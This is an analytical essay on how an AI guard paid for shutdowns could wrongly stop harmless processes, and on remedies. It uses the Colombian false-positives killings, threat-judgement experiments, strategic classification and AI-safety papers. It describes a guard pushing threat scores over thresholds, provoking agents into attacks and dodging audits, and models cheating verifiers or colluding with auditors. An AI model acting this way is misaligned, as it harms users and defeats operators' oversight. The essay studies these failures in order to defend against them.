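Doubling the rewards doubles officers' effort on both guerrillas and civilians. Officers stop killing civilians for reward only if *α* is zero, meaning they can't pass off any civilian as a guerrilla. Weak courts increase the effort on civilians but, in this version of the model, not the effort on guerrillas. This makes it possible to test the more innocent explanation that civilians died by accident in real fighting. If accidents explained all the civilian deaths, stronger rewards should have raised the number of guerrillas killed more where courts were weak, because officers there could also get credit for the accidental deaths.

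### Colonels, generals and local courts

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010 and treated 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong incentives. To identify where officers cared most about the rewards, they looked at which brigades were led by colonels. The armed forces had grown from about 160,000 soldiers in 2002 to about 430,000 by the end of the decade, and there weren't enough generals to lead the new brigades, so the army put colonels in charge of many of them. Promotion from colonel to general is very difficult in Colombia, which gave colonels more reason to want impressive results. To measure how weak the courts were, the researchers used the share of complaints against public officials that concerned the judiciary before the incentives began.

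The national averages already count against the accident explanation.

| Deaths per municipality and year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians presented as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Actual rebels | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

The rate of civilian killings rose more than ninefold while the army was killing fewer real rebels. During the incentive period, it rose more in places where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and in places with weaker courts. To show the size of these differences, Acemoglu and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how many deaths there would have been if generals had led every brigade, or if every municipality's courts had received the best possible score.

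| Change, 2000–2010 | Civilian deaths (1,181 recorded) | Rebel deaths (8,373 recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Generals lead every brigade | −72 (−6.1%) | −165 (−2.0%) |
| Best score for courts everywhere | −112 (−9.5%) | +128 (+1.5%) |

Weak courts were associated with more murdered civilians but not clearly with more dead rebels, because the estimated effect on rebel deaths is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. One would expect this pattern if officers were fabricating results. The evidence on civilian deaths is stronger for courts than for colonels, since the estimate for courts is about four times its standard error and the estimate for colonels is only about twice.

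These differences are small next to the national rise. At the 2000 to 2002 rate, about 120 civilians would have died this way between 2003 and 2008, but the recorded number is about 1,100. Comparing places can't explain most of that increase, because the rewards applied throughout the country. The rewards may well have caused it, but much else changed at the same time, including the size of the army and where the guerrillas operated.

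### Whether the rewards improved security

Attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not fall more in municipalities with more colonels. The army's own attacks became less common there, which suggests that the rewards didn't make officers fight harder. Local courts also seem to have got worse. The judiciary's share of complaints, 7 percent on average, rose by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points more where colonels led every brigade than where they led none. Officers who profit from false reports have a reason to weaken the courts that could expose them. However, some versions of this estimate show a difference in 2002, before the incentives began, which disappears only when the researchers remove outliers.

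Places where officers had stronger incentives gained no more security than others did. The campaign as a whole may still have worked, since guerrilla attacks fell nationally from 0.96 per municipality per year before 2003 to 0.33 during the incentive period.

The government's figures overstated the campaign's success. The defence ministry counted more than 50,000 guerrillas killed, captured or demobilised between 2002 and 2007, although estimates put the total number of guerrillas at about 15,000.

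### How far the study can show cause

Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects, since something else might have changed in the same places at the same time. Two checks make this less likely. Places with more colonels or weaker courts did not differ from other places in their number of false positives in 2002, and the differences that appeared later were gone by 2009. Colonels also led even more brigades after 2008 than before, so inexperience or poor discipline alone can't explain the killings.

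The results for colonels are more fragile than those for courts. They shrink by 30 to 50 percent when the analysis includes a separate trend for each municipality, and they usually lose statistical significance without the control variables. The data also record where a killing took place but not which brigade was responsible.

The drop in killings is hard to interpret too. In 2008 the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government then changed the rewards, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit to investigate. Killings of civilians almost stopped, but because these changes came together, nobody can say how much the change in rewards contributed.

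### Seeing more threats as threats become rare

The Colombian soldiers knew that their victims weren't guerrillas. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people's judgement itself seems to have changed, without any reward for finding more threats.

In the experiment on threats, 48 students looked at computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and decided whether the person was a threat. The 60 faces ranged smoothly from not very threatening to very threatening, based on other people's ratings. In the first 200 of 800 trials, half the faces came from the threatening end of the range. This share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 40, 28, 16 and finally 6 percent, where it stayed for the last 450 trials.

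The group that saw a constant share of threatening faces judged the same faces the same way at the beginning and end. The other group became more likely to call a given face a threat, including faces near the middle of the scale that they had earlier judged harmless. Levari and colleagues report this result as curves and a regression coefficient (4.84, 95 percent confidence interval 3.12 to 6.53) rather than as a simple percentage increase in faces called threats.

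The experiments tested warnings and payment only with coloured dots, which people sorted into blue and not blue. Telling 39 participants in advance whether blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. In another experiment, with 91 participants, some were asked to judge consistently, and some of these were also told that the five most consistent people would each get $10. The shift occurred in every group that saw fewer blue dots. Going by the regression coefficients, it was about 30 percent smaller with the offer of payment than with no special instruction, so paying people may help a little. Larger payments might do more, and nobody in these experiments was paid to judge faces consistently.

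Judgments also shifted when 84 students reviewed research proposals. Once unethical proposals became rare, the students began to reject ambiguous ones of a kind they had approved earlier.

One explanation is that people judge a case partly by its position on the whole scale and partly by its rank among the cases they have seen. For example, the 28th of the 60 faces is just on the harmless side of the middle, 47 percent of the way up the scale. When half the faces people see are threatening, it also ranks above about 47 percent of them. When only 6 percent are threatening, it ranks above about 88 percent. If people give position and rank equal weight, the face's apparent threat level rises from 0.47 to 0.67.

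### Feedback can reverse the shift

Studies of airport baggage screening had found the opposite, with people missing more weapons as weapons became rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn if they were right. In an online experiment, 51 people judged coloured dots as the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, they called more of the unclear dots blue, as in the earlier experiments. When a message after each answer showed whether it was correct, the same people called fewer of them blue.

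Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "no" more often and assume they have become too strict, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. Someone who misjudges 10 percent of each kind of dot makes five misses and five false alarms in 100 trials when half the dots are blue. When only a tenth are blue, the same person makes one miss and nine false alarms, so saying "blue" less readily seems the obvious correction.

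Feedback therefore replaced one error with another, and people given feedback missed even some of the bluest dots. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback round first didn't widen their category in the round without feedback. Fingerprint examiners in another study, which Lyu and colleagues discuss, became stricter with feedback but didn't change without it. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites later studies of social judgements that found widening when people judged women's body size but not when they judged men's.

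### Related tests on AI models

Albrecht and Spektor also tested a small neural network that keeps some memory of earlier inputs. It learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a low and a high category, and high numbers became rare halfway through its training data. On test data in which high numbers were still rare, it recognised nearly all the low numbers but only 61 percent of the high ones, the opposite of what people did without feedback.

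The network was trained with the correct label for every example, though, so it was arguably closer to the people who received feedback. A threat classifier trained on correct labels is in a similar position, so if attacks become rare in its training data, it may miss more attackers instead of flagging more harmless parties. The network had only one unit in its memory layer, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

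Related experiments have tested whether a language model's verdict depends on the other cases it sees. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions on two tasks, judging whether social media comments were harmful and grading short answers. On an easier task, rating reviews, only 2.9 to 3.9 percent changed. Somewhat larger models were more stable on the two harder tasks, but 6 to 15 percent of their decisions still changed.

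Overall accuracy barely moved, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if the surrounding cases account for only 1 percent of the variation in scores and the threshold is at the median, replacing those cases changes about 4.5 percent of decisions. A guard that could choose which processes its classifier scored together would have one more way to influence the scores.

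*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that a model's own earlier verdicts also affect its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either alone or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. These shifted answers by about five percentage points on average, and roughly twice as much for items on which the model's answers had wavered when the items were shown alone. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because about 7 percent of the answers contained no clear verdict.

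The two experiments show that a language model's standard can shift with the cases it has recently seen, particularly for unclear cases. Neither experiment made threats gradually rarer, so they don't show whether the model's idea of a threat would widen or narrow as threats disappeared.

### What carries over to a trained guard

The Colombian cases are strong evidence that people will apply a false label for a reward, even when someone dies as a result. A guard could do the same from trained habit without knowing that the label is false, and this may make the problem harder to discover. The Colombian cases came to light partly through confessions, witnesses and badly staged bodies. A guard that had only learned to run long scans on certain processes would have no deception to confess, and its records would be genuine.

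The soldiers' choice of victims also differs from what the simple model of a guard predicts. They typically chose people they knew were not guerrillas, including petty criminals, homeless people and people with mental illnesses, rather than unclear cases such as people who might have been helping the guerrillas. Planting a gun was about equally easy whoever the victim was, so the soldiers gained little by choosing someone who already looked suspicious. It made more sense to choose people who were easy to kill and whose deaths few would investigate. A guard that could fabricate evidence would probably also pick the easiest targets, however low their original threat scores. The model's prediction that a guard will concentrate on unclear cases depends on evidence being harder to produce the further a case is from the threshold.

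The experiments on rare threats apply more to the people who work with a guard than to a fixed classifier, which gives the same process the same score however rare attacks have become. But those people may label the training examples for the next version. If the guard on the computing cluster stops most attacks, its reviewers will see fewer real threats and may start to label a large weather simulation as suspicious. The next classifier would then learn the wider category from their labels, even though no one intended to widen it.

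These reviewers would also get little feedback on processes the guard has shut down, so they are more like the people who widened their category than the people who narrowed it. A guard that gains from shutdowns would have no reason to correct the reviewers.

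## Ways to weaken the incentive, and what each costs

The operators of the computing cluster can make wrongful shutdowns less attractive to the guard in several ways. Each leaves some route to them open, and most let more attackers through or slow the response to attackers. Below, *G* is again the guard's gain from a shutdown, and raising a threat score by *d* carries a penalty of *k* × *d*, with *k* = 10. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags 18 of the 20 hostile processes and five harmless ones when there is no pressure on the scores. With pressure at *G* = 1, it flags all 20 hostile processes and 20 harmless ones.

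### A stricter threshold

A guard with *G* = 1 can profitably raise a score by up to 0.1, so the operators could raise the threshold by the same amount. With the threshold at 0.9, the guard raises the ten scores between 0.8 and 0.9 over the threshold and leaves lower scores unchanged. The classifier then flags 18 hostile and five harmless processes, as it would with a threshold of 0.8 and no pressure.

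*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which setting the threshold above the true cut-off makes every decision correct. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point added to a score subtracts a third from that. If the threshold is 52, an applicant with a true score of 50 still gains a third by reaching it, while one with 49 would gain nothing and doesn't bother. But qualified applicants with 50 or 51 have to inflate their scores to be accepted. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds in a similar model that the best threshold is never below the true cut-off.

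The correction is right only if the guard raises scores as much as the operators expect. If it doesn't raise them at all, a threshold of 0.9 misses eight of the 20 attackers instead of two. If *G* is 2, the guard gets 20 hostile and 20 harmless processes flagged, the same result as before the correction.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that raising the threshold improves accuracy only up to a point, while the "social burden" never falls as the threshold rises. The social burden is the average effort that a person who deserves a positive result would need to get one. On the cluster, it is the effort the guard needs to get permission to act against a real attacker. If scores are spread evenly within each band, the average is 0.05 per attacker at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.30 at 0.9. A loan applicant would bear this burden personally,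 but on the cluster it also falls on the users, because the attacker keeps running while the guard gathers evidence. At *G* = 1, the guard doesn't bother with the two attackers that score between 0.7 and 0.8.

### Penalties for false positives

Suppose auditors check a share *p* of all shutdowns, and the guard loses *H* for each harmless process they find was shut down. At *G* = 1, the expected penalty *pH* must be at least about 1.13 to deter a guard that can't tell which 15 of the 17 processes between 0.7 and 0.8 are harmless. *H* must then be at least about 11.3 if auditors check 10 percent of shutdowns, and about 113 if they check 1 percent.

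The penalty can also be too high. Between 0.8 and 0.9, where the guard already has permission, four of the ten processes are harmless. Once *pH* is above 2.5, the expected penalty there exceeds the gain, and the guard leaves all ten running, including the six attackers. The operators must therefore keep *pH* between about 1.13 and 2.5. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion for institutions that check people's claims. Because audits sometimes accuse honest people, total welfare is highest when enforcement is just strong enough to deter gaming.

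Frequent audits with small penalties can deter as well as rare audits with large ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers rare audits and severe penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent audits and milder penalties. Rare audits also make a poor training signal, though operators might prefer them because they take less work. If 1 percent of shutdowns are audited, a guard in training that shuts down all 15 harmless processes has an 86 percent chance that nobody checks any of them. Most rounds of training would then reward those shutdowns. Severe penalties can also harm whoever imposes them. *Audit Games* (2013) gives the example of a hospital where high fines create a bad working environment and reduce productivity. A guard that has received a few huge penalties by mistake might hesitate to stop obvious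 attacks.

Auditors need a reason to audit, too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that gains Ω from misbehaving and an auditor that decides whether to check it. Let *D* be the difference between the solver's reward after a good verdict and after a bad one. The auditor earns *C* for catching misconduct, pays *A* for each audit and loses *E* for a false alarm. In the simplest version, their interests balance when

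share of good behaviour = (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *E*) and audit rate = Ω/*D*.

With Ω = 1, *D* = 10, *C* = 10, *A* = 1 and *E* = 2, the solver behaves well 75 percent of the time and the auditor checks 10 percent of cases. Doubling the penalty *D* cuts the audit rate to 5 percent but leaves good behaviour at 75 percent. The heavier penalty makes misconduct less attractive, so auditing becomes less worthwhile, and misconduct becomes attractive again. Raising *C*, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 10 to 22 increases good behaviour to 87.5 percent.

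This balance isn't stable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both sides' rewards during training. In their tests on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 percent compared with their best alternatives. Programming is a favourable test, since running the code usually shows whether it works.

On the cluster, somebody has to find out whether a stopped process was harmless. The operators could run a saved copy in isolation, but a malicious program waiting for a command might do nothing for weeks. If auditors instead accept the threat score as the true label, stopping any process the guard has pushed over the threshold counts as correct, and the penalty has no effect.

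### Force in proportion to the score

The operators could also remove the jump at the threshold. Suppose the guard may take away a share of a process's capacity equal to its threat score *s*, and gains *G* × *s* from doing so. If it raises the score by *d*, it gains *Gd* and loses *kd*. As long as *G* is less than *k*, the guard moves no scores. Once *G* exceeds *k*, it raises the score of every process on the cluster to 1.

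Under this rule, the guard also uses some force against every process. If the 900 clearly harmless processes score 0.1 on average, together they lose as much capacity as 90 full shutdowns would remove. A narrower ramp avoids most of this harm. For example, the guard could have no permission below 0.7, full permission from 0.9, and partial permission that rises evenly in between. The guard has no reason to push scores as long as the ramp is wider than *G*/*k*, which is 0.1 at *G* = 1. The table measures force in full shutdowns, so two processes that each lose half their capacity count as one.

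| Rule at *G* = 1 | Force against harmless processes | Force against the 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at 0.8, no pressure | 5 | 18 |
| Jump at 0.8, with pressure | 20 | 20 |
| Ramp from 0.7 to 0.9 | 7.75 | 17 |

The ramp does much less harm than the jump under pressure, but it can slow an attacker without stopping it. A thief that scores 0.85 keeps a quarter of its capacity, so it can still copy every file if it has four times as long. The ramp also stops working if the guard gains more than expected. At *G* = 3, the guard pushes everything that scores above 0.6 to the top of the ramp, including 40 harmless processes.

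Where partial force makes no sense, the operators could use a lottery. A process that scores 0.75 would then have a 25 percent chance of becoming eligible for shutdown. Braverman and Garg prove that, under simple assumptions about the effort needed to change features, the most efficient lottery gives nobody a reason to change theirs. They measure efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier outperforms the best fixed one, but warns that existing regulations may limit its use.

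But lotteries are hard to maintain. Once nobody games the scores, whoever runs the classifier would improve its accuracy by returning to a sharp threshold, which would bring the gaming back. Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurements themselves noisier, since it is easier to commit to having less information than to ignore information one already has. The guard on the cluster must also get only one draw per process. With ten draws for the process that scores 0.75, its chance of getting permission at least once would rise from 25 to 94 percent.

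### Judging the target as it would have been

None of these changes helps much when the guard provokes a harmless agent into a real attack, because the attacker's high score is then correct. The operators could instead base permission on what the agent would have done if the guard had left it alone. In the earlier example, the guard provoked 100 agents and 30 of them attacked. None would have attacked unprovoked, so the guard would get no permission against any of them. The guard would lose 0.1 for each provocation and gain nothing.

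Armstrong, Leike and colleagues develop this idea in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) for agents that learn what to aim for while they act. In their main example, a child will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to the child, and being a doctor 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change the expected result. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change.

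Keeping the expected result fixed isn't enough to remove the incentive. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins instead. There is still a 50 percent chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now get its reward by losing, which is much easier. A guard could similarly lower an attacker's score and raise a competitor's while keeping the average score unchanged.

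Armstrong and colleagues make a process uninfluenceable by asking what would have happened under a fixed default policy. If someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward a person will write in an envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. Applied to the guard, this gives

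P(threat | *μ*) = Σ P(*h* | *π*, *μ*) × P(threat | *h*),

where *μ* is the true state of the cluster, *π* is the default policy and the sum covers every history *h* that could follow from it. The default might be to run one standard scan and otherwise leave the process alone. Long scans then can't change the verdict either, though this also means ignoring good evidence that the guard finds outside the standard scan.

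In one experiment, both parents would have said "doctor". An ordinary learning agent avoided asking them because, as long as it didn't know their answer, it could give equal weight to both careers and go straight for the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the plan scored −0.1 by the correct standard. The agent with the counterfactual rule scored 0.9. A guard could similarly avoid clearing a suspect process by never running the scan that would show it is harmless.

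A rule about permission has a serious drawback if the guard provokes an agent by accident. The guard has to stand by while the agent goes through the users' files, because the agent would not have attacked if left alone. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* suggests a way to avoid this by changing how training scores the guard's decisions, without changing what the guard is permitted to do. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns a reward of 10. The modified agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the modified agent takes the short path.

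A guard trained this way would evaluate a provocation as if the agent would stay calm, and so would expect no gain from it. If an attack began anyway, the guard would treat the attack as given and stop it. This seems better than a counterfactual rule for permission because users stay protected.

Both approaches depend on a forecast of what the other party would have done. The paper on path-specific objectives shows that experiments alone generally can't reveal such effects over more than one step, so the designers need a good simulation or further assumptions. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The operators would therefore have to settle most of the definition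 of a threat in advance, which is hard for the unclear cases.

### A classifier run by someone else

It may be simpler to give the classifier to a separate assessor that gains nothing from shutdowns. If the assessor also collects its own evidence and the guard can't affect it, the classifier flags the same 23 processes as it does without pressure, however large *G* is. The two missed attackers and five false positives remain, since independence doesn't make a classifier more accurate.

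The guard may still be able to influence what the assessor measures, for instance by congesting the network. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a related method called decoupled approval, in which an agent takes one action but receives the reward for a different one drawn from the same policy. The assessor could similarly score a process at times the guard doesn't know about. This would make congesting the network a much less reliable tactic, but it wouldn't stop the guard from provoking real attacks or targeting the easiest flagged processes.

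An assessor that doesn't benefit from the use of force may also have no incentive to be careful. Rewarding it for each threat it finds would give it the same motive as the guard. Rewarding it for accuracy requires true labels, which are as hard to get here as they are for audits. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a solver and an auditor may collude. The economic work they draw on recommends paying enforcers enough to make collusion not worth the risk. If the assessor and the guard are both AI models, they might make the same mistakes without colluding, particularly if they come from the same developer.

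An intruder can keep working while the guard waits for a second opinion. If it copies 100 files a minute and the assessor needs ten minutes, it gets 1,000 files. The operators could let the guard freeze a process while the assessor decides, and leave the capacity that process was using idle so that the guard's own jobs don't benefit. A false alarm would then delay a harmless process by ten minutes. This is probably the best arrangement where a pause does little damage, but a frozen hospital system or an injured person may not recover.

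### Referring unclear cases to people

The classifier could also refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. Suppose the guard may shut down processes that score 0.9 or above on its own, must leave those below 0.7 alone, and refers the rest. Without optimization pressure, 13 processes are shut down immediately, one of them harmless. The reviewers receive 27 cases, eight of them hostile. If they judge every case correctly, the guard stops all 20 hostile processes with one false positive.

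Under optimization pressure, the guard has a new incentive to push scores up to 0.9, where it can avoid review. Between 0.8 and 0.9, six of ten processes are hostile, so a referral gives the guard a 60 percent chance of permission. At *G* = 1, avoiding review is therefore worth 0.4, which makes a push of up to 0.04 worthwhile. If the scores are evenly spread, the guard pushes about four of these ten processes over the line, and on average 1.6 of them are harmless. This brings the total to 2.6 false positives, compared with 20 under a single threshold of 0.8.

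This good result depends on the reviewers. If they mistakenly approve shutdown in one in five harmless cases, the guard also gains by pushing harmless processes over the lower line. A referral is then worth 0.2 for a harmless process, so the guard pushes about four of the 20 processes between 0.6 and 0.7 into review. If busy reviewers approve everything, the real threshold is 0.7 and the guard shuts down 40 harmless processes. Review also takes time. At 20 minutes each, 27 cases take one person nine hours, and some attackers keep running for most of that time.

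Abstaining based on the score also misses the classifier's confident errors, such as the new search tool that scored 0.95 because the training data contained nothing like it. The operators could refer unfamiliar processes too, whatever their scores, but the guard would then gain by making an unfamiliar process look like a familiar threat.

A guard that can choose when to abstain may do so too often. Agarwal and colleagues found that when they trained only the solver, it abstained on almost everything. Training it together with an auditor, with adjustable rewards for both, avoided this. A guard penalized heavily for mistakes and not at all for referrals would probably also refer nearly every case.

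### Training against the guard's best tricks

The operators can try to find the classifier's errors before the guard does, as ReQueST did in a simple simulated world. They would search for harmless processes, or ways of presenting them, that get high threat scores.

This should make scores on the cluster harder to push. If it doubles *k* to 20, a guard with *G* = 1 has reason to push a score by at most 0.05, so it adds about seven or eight harmless processes instead of 15. But if *G* also doubles, the improvement disappears. The benefit can be much larger against lucky presentations. The guard had a 74 percent chance of getting the harmless backup job over the threshold within 1,000 tries. If training reduces the standard deviation of the job's scores from 0.10 to 0.06, the guard would need about 2.4 million tries for a 50 percent chance.

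Recent evidence comes from work on verifiers, the programs that grade AI coding agents. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox that the agent couldn't modify. A "hacker" model then read the verifier's code and looked for ways to get full marks without doing the task, and a "fixer" model repaired whatever the hacker had exploited. The two models repeated these steps for up to 15 rounds. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, played both roles, but the resulting verifiers also resisted stronger attackers. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 managed to cheat on 102 tasks.

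| What the attacker knew | Original verifier | After separation | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

A guard that runs its classifier all day is probably most like the attacker in the last row, which still succeeded in most attempts. That attacker's success rate fell from 96.1 to 76.8 percent in the first two rounds of repair, but only from 67.0 to 63.1 percent in the last five. More rounds might lower it further, though each seems to achieve less than the one before. Hiding the classifier's workings from the guard would also help, if the guard doesn't need to run it.

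One task shows why repeated attacks matter. The hacker replaced the function for comparing answers with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker found a way to overwrite it. The fixer then built the checks directly into the tests. Opus 5 failed all three attempts against this final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a collection of attacks.

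Repairs can also make a verifier reject honest work. Zeng and colleagues therefore reviewed each patch, checked that known honest solutions still passed, and had a model solve the task again from scratch. Opus 5 originally solved 93.1 percent of tasks honestly, compared with 91.2 percent after repairs with these checks and 71.2 percent after repairs without them, although attacks were also somewhat less successful without the checks. A threat classifier could similarly learn to resist tricks by calling fewer things threats, so its operators would have to retest it on known attackers after every repair.

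A program can usually check the answer to a coding task, but it can't check whether an unclear case is a threat. If the search finds a way to give the weather simulation a high score, everyone can agree that this is an error. But labellers may disagree about a program that could be used for an attack but has done nothing yet, and training can't resolve their disagreement.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

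Quantilization changes how the guard chooses its actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at that AI safety institute, which Taylor presented in 2016. It starts from a base distribution *γ* of actions, for example how likely a human administrator would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from it at random. Apart from ties, the probability of choosing action *a* is

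*P*(*a*) = *γ*(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the best fraction, and 0 otherwise.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of an agent that imitates the administrators. This holds even for harms nobody has thought of, which makes quantilization attractive when designers don't trust the goal they have written down.

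Suppose an administrator's handling pushes a harmless process over the threshold one time in 1,000. There are 15 harmless processes between 0.7 and 0.8.

| *q* | Highest chance of pushing one process | Most of the 15 pushed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 15 |

A guard that maximises its gain would push all 15. With *q* = 0.1, it would push one at most about once every seven rounds. Quantilization also makes the guard less likely to build a second agent to maximise on its behalf, because administrators rarely do that.

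The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare in the base distribution. If administrators often shut down large simulations that get in their way, the guard can do so up to 1/*q* times as often. A distribution based on the Colombian units that killed civilians for rewards would include those killings. Taylor also shows that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the guard quantilizes two decisions separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. With ten decisions, a particular combination can become ten billion times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from the combination. For example, one long scan may do little, but hundreds at once could clog the network and raise every score on the cluster.

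*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee holds as long as the stated reward never underestimates an action's true value by more than some fixed amount. If it can underestimate the true value without limit, either plain imitation or maximising the stated reward has a better guarantee. A guard whose reward ignores the harm to other people's processes meets the first condition, since that harm can only lower the true value.

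Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad rewards. In one, a two-dimensional robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. An agent that maximised the reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on the true goal in all three tasks. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at a driving task and at pinball.

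Newer methods apply similar restraint to language models that generate *N* answers and pick the one with the highest reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from answers that are unlike the model's typical ones. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds noise to the choice. If the reward's errors follow a bell curve, the average error of the chosen answer grows without limit as *N* increases under the ordinary method, but with noise it approaches

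(standard deviation of the errors)²/(scale of the noise).

For the backup job with a standard deviation of 0.10 and noise of the same scale, the limit is 0.10, so the average score of the chosen presentation would stay at about 0.60 however many presentations the guard tried, instead of reaching 0.89 after 10,000 tries. The guard has no reason to add this noise itself, so the operators would have to build it into the selection.

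This restraint makes it harder for the guard to respond to something new. If only one in 100,000 administrators would think of the right response to an unfamiliar attack, a guard with *q* = 0.01 would choose that response at most once in 1,000 attempts.

### Which remedy answers which route

The remedies can be combined, and several address problems that others leave. For example, an independent assessor prevents the guard from influencing the scores, and a path-specific objective removes the guard's reason to provoke attacks.

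| Remedy | Routes it weakens | Routes it leaves open | Price in missed attacks or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9 | Small pushes to the score | Larger pushes, provocation | Misses eight attackers instead of two if the guard doesn't push |
| Penalties for false positives | Pushed scores, fooled classifiers, competitors treated as threats | Provocation, mistakes that auditors can't recognise | Leaves six more attackers running if the expected penalty exceeds 2.5 |
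| Force in proportion to the score | Pushes across a sharp line | Provocation, any push once the gain is large enough | Slows some attackers without stopping them |
| Judging the target without the guard's influence | Provocation, pushed scores | Picking the easiest or most profitable targets | Ignores some good evidence; a rule about permission also leaves provoked attackers running |
| Independent assessor | Pushed scores, selective investigation | Provocation, picking the easiest targets | Delays each response, unless the guard may freeze the process |
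| Referral to reviewers | Pushes on unclear cases | Confident errors, provocation | Takes nine hours to review 27 cases |
| Training against tricks | Inputs that fool the classifier | Provocation, disputed labels | Misses more attackers if nobody retests the classifier on known ones |
| Quantilization | Extreme plans, rare tricks | Bad habits in the base distribution, harmful combinations | Rarely finds an unusual response to a new attack |
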